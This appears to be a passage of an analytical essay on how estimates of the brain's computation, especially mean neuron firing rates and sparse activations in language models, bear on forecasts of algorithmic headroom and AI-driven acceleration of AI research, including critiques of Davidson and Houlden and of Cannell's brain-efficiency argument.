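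Experimental evidence suggests that a fall in activity can be informative. In *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons*, Pérez-Ortega, Akrouh and Yuste (2024) used calcium imaging in the visual cortex of awake mice and found that each visual stimulus activated some neurons and specifically inactivated others. The two groups together predicted the orientation of the stimulus better than the summed activity of individual neurons. But a stimulus can inactivate only a neuron that was already firing, so the result applies to pauses in activity, not to neurons that hardly ever fire.

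Silence can carry information, but that is not a reason to count every silent synapse. When a neuron's inputs stop, its voltage drifts back towards its resting level, and a computer captures this when it updates the neuron. With the simple threshold model, updating every neuron takes 1e13 FLOP/s, the same as the event count at 0.1 Hz. The computer does not also have to check each neuron's thousand or more synapses to confirm that no input arrived.

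### What ordinary processors gain from zeros

Computer hardware provides a more practical argument for dense counting. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. To skip scattered zeros, a program must track where the nonzero values are and fetch them from irregular places in memory. If an irregular operation takes k times as long as one in a dense block, and a fraction p of the values are nonzero, skipping the zeros saves time only if p × k is less than 1.

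When half the values are zero, skipping them saves time only if each irregular operation takes less than twice as long as a dense one. Usually, only about half of a language model's weights can be set to zero before the quality of its text suffers. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at this level, none of the existing GPU programs for skipping zeros was faster than ordinary dense multiplication. The paper's own method is up to 1.64 times as fast as a leading alternative, but that alternative also skips zeros, so the figure doesn't measure the gain over dense multiplication.

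Zero activations are a closer analogy to silent neurons than zero weights are. An activation is the output of one of a network's units, and an activation function called ReLU replaces every negative output with zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with ReLU and 1.5 billion parameters. Each of its feed-forward layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, had 5,632 hidden units, and an average of 911 were active for a given token (a word or part of a word). A small penalty on activity during training reduced the average to fewer than 30, or about 0.5% of the units.

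Most recent language models use a smoother function, SiLU, which produces no exact zeros to skip. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) replaced SiLU partway through training with a function that sets negative values to zero, and added a penalty on activity. These changes raised the share of zeros to about 90% and increased the model's prediction error by less than 1%.

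The actual gains in speed were much smaller than the share of zeros might suggest:

| Source | Zero activations | What ran | Speed relative to dense version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | Over 99% | Whole model, 2 billion parameters, large batches on GPUs | 1.21 times (use), 1.22 times (training) |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 90% | Feed-forward layers only, 5.8 billion parameters, GPU | 2.06 times, or 3.31 with a redesigned layer |
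| Lomeli and colleagues | 90% | Whole model, 5.8 billion parameters, ordinary processor | 1.53 times, or 1.88 with a redesigned layer |
| *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* | 50% | Whole models, 7 to 8 billion parameters, one sequence at a time, GPU | Up to 1.6 times |

One reason is that the computer has to find out which units are inactive. The feed-forward layers in these models have three weight matrices, and the first, called the gate, determines which units output zero. The computer must multiply by the whole gate matrix before it can skip anything in the other two. If s is the share of zeros, the work falls by a factor of at most

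3 ÷ (3 − 2s).

Skipping zeros can speed up these layers by at most 2.5 times at 90% zeros, and never by more than 3 times. Lomeli and colleagues' redesigned layer uses a gate that needs much less computation, which raises the limit at 90% zeros to about 6 times, but they measured a speedup of only 3.31 times. Skipping zeros in these layers also doesn't speed up the rest of the model.

Batching reduces the gain further. A GPU usually processes many tokens together, and different tokens activate different units. If each unit is active for 10% of tokens, independently of the others, a batch of 32 tokens activates about 97% of the units at least once. Real tokens share more of their active units than this assumes, but Lomeli and colleagues still consider sparse activations useful mainly when a model generates one token at a time. Cetin and colleagues measured large batches, for which dense multiplication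 is fastest. This helps explain why their models were only about a fifth faster with over 99% zeros. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, trained 1.5% more slowly than its dense counterpart.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, describing the time needed for a layer's multiplications as falling roughly in proportion to the share of zeros, given good enough software. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) comes fairly close to this, with a speedup of up to 1.6 times at 50% zeros, where the most possible is 2 times. But such speedups come from handling one sequence at a time, and *La RoSA* (2025) notes that they also require specially written GPU programs.

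Despite these results, a brain simulation may be able to skip silent synapses. At an average firing rate of 0.1 Hz and with 10-millisecond steps, only 0.1% of synapses receive a spike in any step. Skipping the rest would save time even if the irregular operations this requires were almost 1,000 times as slow as dense ones.

### Which count of an AI model's FLOPs to compare with the brain's

The usual count of an AI model's FLOPs combines the two conventions. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of several separate networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One model that Lomeli and colleagues tested uses two of its eight experts at a time. The usual count leaves out the other six, as event counting leaves out silent synapses. But it includes every multiplication by zero within the selected experts,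 as dense counting does.

Lomeli and colleagues brought the share of zero activations in this model to 88.6%. Counting all eight experts would multiply the usual operation count for these layers by 4, while leaving out the operations that the zeros make unnecessary would divide it by about 2.4. The highest and lowest counts therefore differ by a factor of about 10, compared with 1,000 for the brain's synapses at 0.1 Hz with 10-millisecond steps.

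Event counting is closer to the usual count for an AI model, because both leave out most idle parts. For feed-forward layers of the standard design, the remaining mismatch is at most a factor of 3. A dense count for the brain is more like counting every expert in a mixture-of-experts model at every token. A dense count also requires a time step, and changing this from 10 milliseconds to 1 raises the count tenfold. The brain's anatomy doesn't supply a natural step comparable to a language model's token.

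Dense counting is still appropriate for some purposes. Someone who wants to run a brain-like network on particular GPUs needs to know how many operations the program will perform. If the program stores the connections as ordinary matrices and multiplies them in full, that number is the dense count, however few neurons fire.

### From rarely active to unused

A network with 99% of its neurons silent at a given moment could do the same work with a hundredth of the neurons only if the same 1% were active every time. In the earlier example of 46 neurons with two active at a time, 44 are silent at any moment, but removing ten neurons would cut the number of possible pairs from 1,035 to 630.

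A unit that is rarely active may be needed for rare situations. Cetin and colleagues found that predictable tokens, such as fragments of web addresses, activated the fewest units, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more. Some units in very sparse networks are wasted because no input activates them. Cetin and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that preventing these "dead" units improves the networks' performance. A short test would not distinguish a dead unit from one that responds only to unusual text.

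Neurons that fire regularly can seem unrelated to a task and still carry information about it. Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019), in *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard a 4-kilohertz tone, but not for six other tones. They recorded 103 cells in the auditory cortex and 74 in a frontal area called FR2. The rats performed worse when a drug inactivated either region, so both seem to matter for the task.

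Of the 177 cells, 107 (60%) had no obvious response. Their average firing rate did not change significantly after a tone or climb steadily during a trial. Insanally and colleagues therefore looked at the intervals between spikes. For each cell, they worked out how common each interval was after the target tone and after the other tones. Then, in trials they had not used for this step, they used each successive interval to update the probability that the rat had heard the target. They used the same method to predict whether the rat would respond.

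Of the 107 cells without an obvious response, 28 (26%) carried significant information about the tone and 32 (30%) about the rat's choice. Among the 70 cells with an obvious response, the figures were 56% and 61%. At the significance level the researchers used, chance would produce about five positive results among 107 cells, so these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Small groups of cells also predicted the rats' mistakes better when the groups included more cells without an obvious response.

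The method also worked on recordings from an earlier experiment in which rats had to switch between two rules. Some cells fired at similar rates under both rules, but the intervals between their spikes were a better guide to which rule applied than the intervals of cells whose rates differed.

A later study of mice, *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, found that cells without an obvious response were preferentially recruited during learning. Cells that seem idle in a trained animal may therefore have helped it learn the skill.

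These experiments show that averaging a cell's firing rate over trials can miss what the cell contributes. They provide less evidence about silent neurons, because every cell in Insanally and colleagues' sample fired often enough for an electrode to detect it, and the method needs at least two spikes to measure an interval. The rest of the brain also may not use the information that a computer can extract from a cell.

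The energy that spikes require is a better reason to suspect spare capacity. A neuron that fires in 0.1% of 10-millisecond bins can carry at most 0.011 bits per bin, whereas one that fires in half of them could carry 1 bit, almost 90 times as much. Neurons may fire rarely because spikes use so much energy, and not because the brain's computations work best that way. On a GPU that multiplies dense matrices, a zero takes as long to process as any other number, so low activity saves no time. The best active fraction on such hardware would therefore be larger than the few percent that Lennie considered optimal for neurons.

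But a unit that can signal more does not necessarily make the network much more capable. A network stores most of what it has learned in its connections, and their number stays the same. Cetin and colleagues' models are a rough test, because they ran on hardware that did not penalise activity. Even without the added penalty on activity in training, 84% of the hidden units in the 1.5-billion-parameter model were inactive for a typical token. Cutting the number of active units about thirtyfold, from 911 to fewer than 30, barely changed the model's accuracy and raised its prediction error by less than 2%, so the extra activity had brought only a small benefit.

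Small differences in prediction error can still take a lot of training to make up. After Lomeli and colleagues changed their models to produce 90% zeros, the models needed extra training equal to 38% to 69% of the original run to return to their earlier error. If neurons are similar, which is far from certain, the large amount of energy that spikes use may make learning noticeably slower, but removing that constraint probably wouldn't give the brain anything like 90 times its present ability.

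## What the uncertainty does to claims about algorithmic headroom

Algorithmic headroom is the factor by which better software could still raise training efficiency, the capability a learning system gains per FLOP of training. Nobody knows the upper limit, so forecasters often start from people, the only known learners with human-level ability. They estimate how many FLOPs a brain performs as a person grows up, compare that with the FLOPs used to train an AI system of similar ability, and then guess how much more efficient than the brain learning could become. The firing rate directly affects the estimate of the brain's FLOPs.

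### Lifetime learning compute

Lifetime learning compute is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the seconds a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so the usual figure is

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP.

This derivation appears in a footnote to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. The 1e15 FLOP/s figure matches the computing power that Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. The total also depends on the chosen learning period. Counting only the first ten years would lower it to 3e23 FLOP, as would dividing the firing rate by three.

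### From automated research to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden ask how far software could improve after AI systems take over AI research. They imagine a system that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume training it takes 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates the largest laboratory could manage by the end of the decade.

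A training run of 1e28 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute as a human's lifetime learning. If the trained system also gets as much out of each FLOP as an expert's brain does, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude because both the training run and the brain's FLOP/s are uncertain. If the training run is fixed at 1e28 FLOP, that range corresponds to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain, which is the same as Carlsmith's range.

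They then list reasons why software could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement | Estimated factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the network | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | At least 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Combining and extending what makes some people more able | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
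| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

The first factor comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of language models, usually called the Chinchilla paper. The paper found that training compute is best used when a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a number adjusted during training. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and count one data point per second, or 1e9 in 30 years. By this standard the brain has far too little data for its size, perhaps because no animal lives long enough to collect more.

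The second factor accounts for how little of their life a person spends studying any one subject. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on it, and spent much of school on poetry or history. The third factor accounts for clearer teaching material and examples of better-than-human work.

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals that have to travel real distances and synapses that can change only in response to what happens near them. Unlike language models, the brain also cannot use the same stored weights in several places. But chips have constraints too, especially in moving data to and from memory, and evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and learning methods to each other.

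The factor for differences between people is based on a rough calculation that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points would correspond to about ten times the computation.

Multiplying the low factors gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some gains may be counted more than once. Adding the gap between the AI system and the brain brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

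Multiplying all the high factors assumes that they all reach their maximum at the same time. If the seven ranges were independent 90% intervals, they would combine to about 6.5 to 11.4 orders of magnitude, and the amount of data would contribute two thirds of the variance. That would raise the bottom of the range more than the top, but the factors overlap, so they probably aren't independent.

The total also mixes two kinds of improvement. Davidson and Houlden treat the gains beyond the brain as increases in capability for the same training compute. They think there could be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, since nobody could train a human-level system with the few operations that a current model uses to produce one token. But in their calculation for the amount of data, they estimate how little compute could match the brain's performance, which is an improvement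 of the second kind.

The only historical comparison they offer is modest. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. This is again a reduction in compute at fixed capability, so it is weak evidence about how far capability could rise at fixed compute.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note published five months before the paper, estimates about 12 orders of magnitude. Its main text puts human lifetime learning at 1e24 FLOP, without showing the multiplication. This is 5 orders below the 1e29 FLOP it gives for a then hypothetical GPT-6, a figure that assumes the step from GPT-4 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Adding 4 to 10 orders from Davidson and Houlden gives a range of 9 to 15, with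 12 as the midpoint. Because it uses their figures, the note is not an independent check on their estimate. The choice between 1e28 and 1e29 FLOP for the AI system shifts the result by one order, as much as a tenfold change in the firing rate.

### What a different firing rate changes

The table below shows the FLOP/s implied by several mean firing rates, assuming 3e14 synapses and 10 FLOPs per synaptic event. Under these assumptions, the standard estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s corresponds to a mean rate of about 0.33 Hz.

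| Mean rate | Brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime FLOP | Gap to 1e28, orders | Gap plus 4 to 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 3e14 | 3e23 | 4.5 | 8.5–14.5 |
| 0.16 Hz | 4.8e14 | 4.8e23 | 4.3 | 8.3–14.3 |
| 1 Hz | 3e15 | 3e24 | 3.5 | 7.5–13.5 |
| 10 Hz | 3e16 | 3e25 | 2.5 | 6.5–12.5 |
| 200 Hz | 6e17 | 6e26 | 1.2 | 5.2–11.2 |

A lower estimate of the average firing rate implies more algorithmic headroom. If neurons fire less often, the brain reaches adult human ability with fewer operations, so it learns more efficiently and AI systems have further to go to match it. Forecasts that assume a lower rate also predict that computers will match the brain's processing power sooner. Anyone who accepts the low rate in those forecasts should also accept that an AI system trained with 1e28 FLOP learns less efficiently relative to the brain.

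The brain's energy supply makes the first three rows much more plausible for humans than the last two. Between average firing rates of 0.1 and 1 Hz, the headroom changes by one order of magnitude out of roughly ten.

Even this effect may disappear when the gain from more data is calculated explicitly. Davidson and Houlden credit Tamay Besiroglu with calculating that a model trained in the proportions the Chinchilla paper recommends could match the brain's performance with about 3e19 FLOP, which is 4.5 orders of magnitude less than 1e24 FLOP.

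In the Chinchilla formula, performance depends on the number of parameters and the number of data points. A lower firing rate changes neither the brain's 1e14 synapses nor its 1e9 seconds of experience, so the 3e19 FLOP should stay the same. At 0.1 Hz, lifetime compute is 3e23 FLOP and the gain from better proportions shrinks to 4 orders. At 10 Hz, lifetime compute is 3e25 FLOP and the gain grows to 6. Adding the gap to 1e28 gives 8.5 orders both times:

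| Mean rate | From 1e28 FLOP to a human lifetime | From a human lifetime to 3e19 FLOP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 4.5 orders | 4.0 orders | 8.5 orders |
| 1 Hz | 3.5 orders | 5.0 orders | 8.5 orders |
| 10 Hz | 2.5 orders | 6.0 orders | 8.5 orders |

Under this method, the firing rate only determines how much of the headroom lies below the brain's efficiency and how much lies above it. The other six factors would multiply the result by the same amount in each row. The firing rate affects the total only if the gain from more data is a fixed factor, as it is in the paper's sum of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

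The cancellation requires the Chinchilla formula to hold for brains, and Davidson and Houlden warn that the best proportions for a brain could be completely different. But the same assumption justifies the high end of their largest factor, so anyone who rejects it should also reduce that factor. That could remove several orders of magnitude of headroom, far more than any plausible correction to the firing rate.

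### The effect on how long progress accelerates

More headroom matters to Davidson and Houlden mainly because it could let AI research speed itself up for longer. In their model, better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they in turn improve the software faster. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. After each doubling of software,

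time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

The parameter p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel, and its median is 0.3. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

The model reduces r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of software. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is D orders away, progress stops accelerating after

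D × (1 − 1/r₀) orders.

With the median r₀ of 1.2, acceleration ends after a sixth of the distance. At the paper's median distance of 11 orders of magnitude, that is after 1.8 orders, which agrees with the paper's statement that progress starts to slow after a few orders. If a firing rate ten times lower increased the distance to 12 orders, acceleration would last until 2.0 orders, only 0.17 orders later.

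The effect is larger when the returns to research are higher. The table applies the model's equations to three distances. Like the paper, it counts four doublings of software per order of magnitude. The peak is the model's fastest pace relative to its pace just after AI takes over research.

| Starting returns, r₀ | Limit 10 orders away | Limit 11 orders away | Limit 12 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
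| 0.6 | Never accelerates | Never accelerates | Never accelerates |
| 1.2 | Until 1.7 orders, peak 1.15 times | Until 1.8 orders, peak 1.17 times | Until 2.0 orders, peak 1.18 times |
| 2.4 | Until 5.8 orders, peak 6.5 times | Until 6.4 orders, peak 7.9 times | Until 7.0 orders, peak 9.4 times |
| 3.6 | Until 7.2 orders, peak 23 times | Until 7.9 orders, peak 31 times | Until 8.7 orders, peak 42 times |

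An extra order of magnitude of headroom raises the peak pace by about 1% at the median r₀, and by about a third at the top of the paper's range for r₀. But raising r₀ from 1.2 to 3.6 multiplies the peak pace by about 26 when there are 11 orders of magnitude of headroom. The model also starts with a jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over research, by a median factor of 8. Davidson and Houlden estimate this jump mostly from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, neither of which uses the brain's FLOP/s.

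The estimate of r₀ is also uncertain. It starts at 1.4, based on Epoch AI's data on computer vision. Allowing for more capable models doubles it to 2.8, and including improvements made after the main training run raises it to 4. It then falls to 3 because the model holds the computing power for experiments constant, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger machines to invent new methods for.

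The last correction, from 1.7 to 1.2, depends on the headroom. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and will improve by about 3 orders by 2030. The first assumption means that r falls by 0.17 per order. The distance therefore enters the model twice. If r starts at 1.7 with today's software and falls evenly to zero, it reaches 1 after 41% of the distance. One extra order of headroom then delays the end of acceleration by 0.41 orders, more than twice the 0.17 that comes from changing the distance alone.

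The 10 orders also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. If a system is 11 orders from the limits after 3 more orders of progress, the distance today is 14 orders, which is the median in the paper's variant that starts from current AI. With 14 orders, r₀ would be about 1.34 instead of 1.2, and acceleration would last for 2.8 orders instead of 1.8. This inconsistency affects the result more than a tenfold change in the firing rate does.

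The firing rate matters most for the extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden give a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that they compress at least ten. Compressing ten years usually requires both high returns and distant limits. After a reader pointed out that the gains beyond the brain could be larger, Davidson reran the model with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude instead of 10. The chance of compressing at least three years hardly changed, but the chance of compressing at least ten rose by roughly 10 percentage points. A tenfold change in the firing rate would shift the whole range of distances to the limits by only one order of magnitude.

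Headroom also limits how efficient software can eventually become. If software can improve on the brain's efficiency only by a fixed factor, each extra order of magnitude of headroom raises that limit tenfold, as would a mean firing rate of 0.1 Hz instead of 1 Hz.

### Objections to the yardstick

The estimated factors for gains beyond the brain rest on little evidence. One reader asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, given that known physical limits hardly constrain the number. Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people how much they thought learning could improve beyond the brain and had others review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was wider than the model's, but still thought the exercise was informative because it could have found no large gains.

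That defence supports substantial headroom better than it supports the upper bound of 10 orders of magnitude. It also shows that the firing rate contributes little to the uncertainty. If the ranges of 2 to 6 orders below the brain's efficiency and 4 to 10 above it are independent 90% intervals, uncertainty about the rate between 0.1 and 1 Hz accounts for about 2% of the variance in the total. A range of 0.1 to 10 Hz would account for about 8%.

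The brain's FLOP/s figure is a budget that would be enough to match what the brain does, though the brain may work quite differently. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for everything a brain does in 30 years, including learning, then some program can reach adult human ability with 1e24 FLOP, and the headroom is at least the 4 orders of magnitude by which current algorithms fall short of the brain's efficiency. The headroom would be larger if a program could reach the same ability with less.

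The weak point is that the budget may not cover learning. A learning rule that required one FLOP for each of 1e14 synapses every millisecond would take 1e26 FLOP over a lifetime and leave a gap of only 2 orders of magnitude. Such a rule could reduce the headroom by more than raising the average firing rate from 0.1 to 1 Hz would.

A FLOP on a chip may also be more or less useful than one in a brain. Forethought's March note acknowledges this about GPT-6 but, for a rough estimate, treats the two as equal. In the August paper, this equality helps define the AI system. An AI company that uses 1e21 FLOP/s to run the system could support a million of them at the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s. With 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 systems per researcher, close to the 900 implied by 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

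Changing the firing rate breaks this match. With 3e14 synapses and 10 FLOPs per event, the same computing power would support 333 brain-equivalents per researcher at 1 Hz, but only 33 at 10 Hz. To replace each researcher with the equivalent of 900, the system would have to be 2.7 times as productive per FLOP as a brain at 1 Hz, or 27 times at 10 Hz. At 0.1 Hz, it could be 3.7 times less productive and still do so. Anyone who changes the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s therefore has to change either this assumption or the definition of the system, because correcting only the gap in training is not enough.

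Counting only the computation in a person's lifetime also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure and a way of learning that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI model starts training from mostly random weights. Including evolution's computation in the brain's training would make the brain look like a far less efficient learner.

However, the genome is too small to hold most of the brain's learning. Davidson and Houlden put its capacity at about 1e9 bits. At about 5 bits each, 1e14 synapses could store 5e14 bits, 500,000 times as much. Evolution therefore passed on something more like the design of a learning system than a trained system. The 1e28 FLOP for the AI system also leaves out researchers' years of searching for better designs, so omitting evolution seems fair when comparing two finished designs. Omitting it would be misleading when estimating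 the work needed to find a design as good as the brain's.

Evolution may also limit the gains from better teaching. One reader of the March note argued that children spend much of their early years building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first two years. If so, better schools would do little to reduce the total learning required. That would weaken the case for large gains from better data, but the brain could still have too little data for its size.

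### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell sees much less headroom. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, the brain's size and cooling, and roughly 10 billion moments of experience. If so, an AI system that matched the brain would already have made most of the possible improvements, leaving little room for a sudden further leap. In his follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he makes clear that he is arguing against the idea that AI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours.

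His argument about energy depends on the mean firing rate. He multiplies 0.5 Hz, a figure he takes from AI Impacts, by about 2e14 synapses to get 1e14 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 10 operations per event, the brain performs 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications and additions per second. He estimates that analogue hardware would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to do this at 8-bit precision, because an analogue signal needs about 100,000 charge carriers to be that precise.

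This minimum is proportional to the firing rate. At 0.1 Hz it falls to between 0.02 and 0.2 watts, which puts the 10-watt brain further from the limit. At 10 Hz it rises to between 2 and 20 watts, which would put the brain at or past the limit. A low rate therefore weakens Cannell's case, just as it increases the headroom in Forethought's.

His estimate for the brain's wiring depends less directly on the firing rate. He assumes that each axon or dendrite carries 10 bits per second on average, which would take about 1 watt for reliable signals or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. But a neuron firing at 0.5 Hz can convey at most about 4.5 bits per second if its spikes are timed to within 10 milliseconds, or 6 if to within 1 millisecond. The wiring estimate therefore seems too high for his own firing rate.

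The rest of his case does not use the mean rate. His argument about speed starts from the highest rates neurons can reach, around 1,000 Hz. His argument about the brain's circuits is that people recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. For learning, he compares how much experience is needed. The Go program AlphaZero, for example, reached champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly the number he thinks a human professional plays in ten years.

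The main published criticism concerns energy. DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) points out that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information and does not require analogue signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts in principle, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of roughly 6,000. Moving information requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires could in principle carry signals inside a computer without loss.

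Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which release all the energy they use to represent a bit, and conceded that he should always say so. Computers that recover this energy may never be practical, and he noted that almost nobody works on them. After this reply, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* described the criticism as unconvincing because it relied on such exotic machines.

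The reply makes Cannell's conclusion a claim about current engineering, which is weaker than one about the laws of physics. Specialists differ on how close the brain is to the limits those laws set. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has highly optimised it for thermodynamic efficiency. Jess Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the minimum energy for erasing information (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. These views are compatible, since evolution could have optimised the brain as far as its cells allow, even if the cells themselves are far from the minimum.

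None of this settles how much algorithms can improve. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, while training efficiency is the capability gained per operation. A better program can improve training efficiency without changing the energy its hardware uses for each operation. Cannell states that *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address the efficiency of the brain's software. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that the crucial step is finding algorithms as capable as the brain's, rather than building hardware as efficient as the brain.

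In the discussion below *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell called his argument about software softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware. The software argument relies on his earlier predictions that larger neural networks would succeed and on how regularly they improve with more computation. He expects some room for better algorithms, but not much.

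His figures do give reason to doubt the largest item in Davidson and Houlden's list. He counts a human's experience in bits instead of data points. A glance contains about a million pixels, which compress to about 100,000 bits, so 10 billion glances make about 1e15 bits. The brain's 2e14 synapses, at 5 bits each, can also store about 1e15 bits, so the brain receives roughly one bit of experience for every bit it can store.

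Cannell estimates that the language model GPT-3 had the same ratio of data to parameters, with about 1e12 bits of each. GPT-3 was trained on about 2.3 tokens per parameter, roughly a ninth of the 20 that the Chinchilla paper recommends. If bits are the right measure, the brain may be short of data by a similar factor. If the brain's data is instead counted as one data point per second, it falls short by a factor of 2 million.

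Neither measure is clearly right. Most of the bits in a glance repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier, and the brain may learn very little from them. But a second of sight and sound probably contains more to learn from than one token of text.
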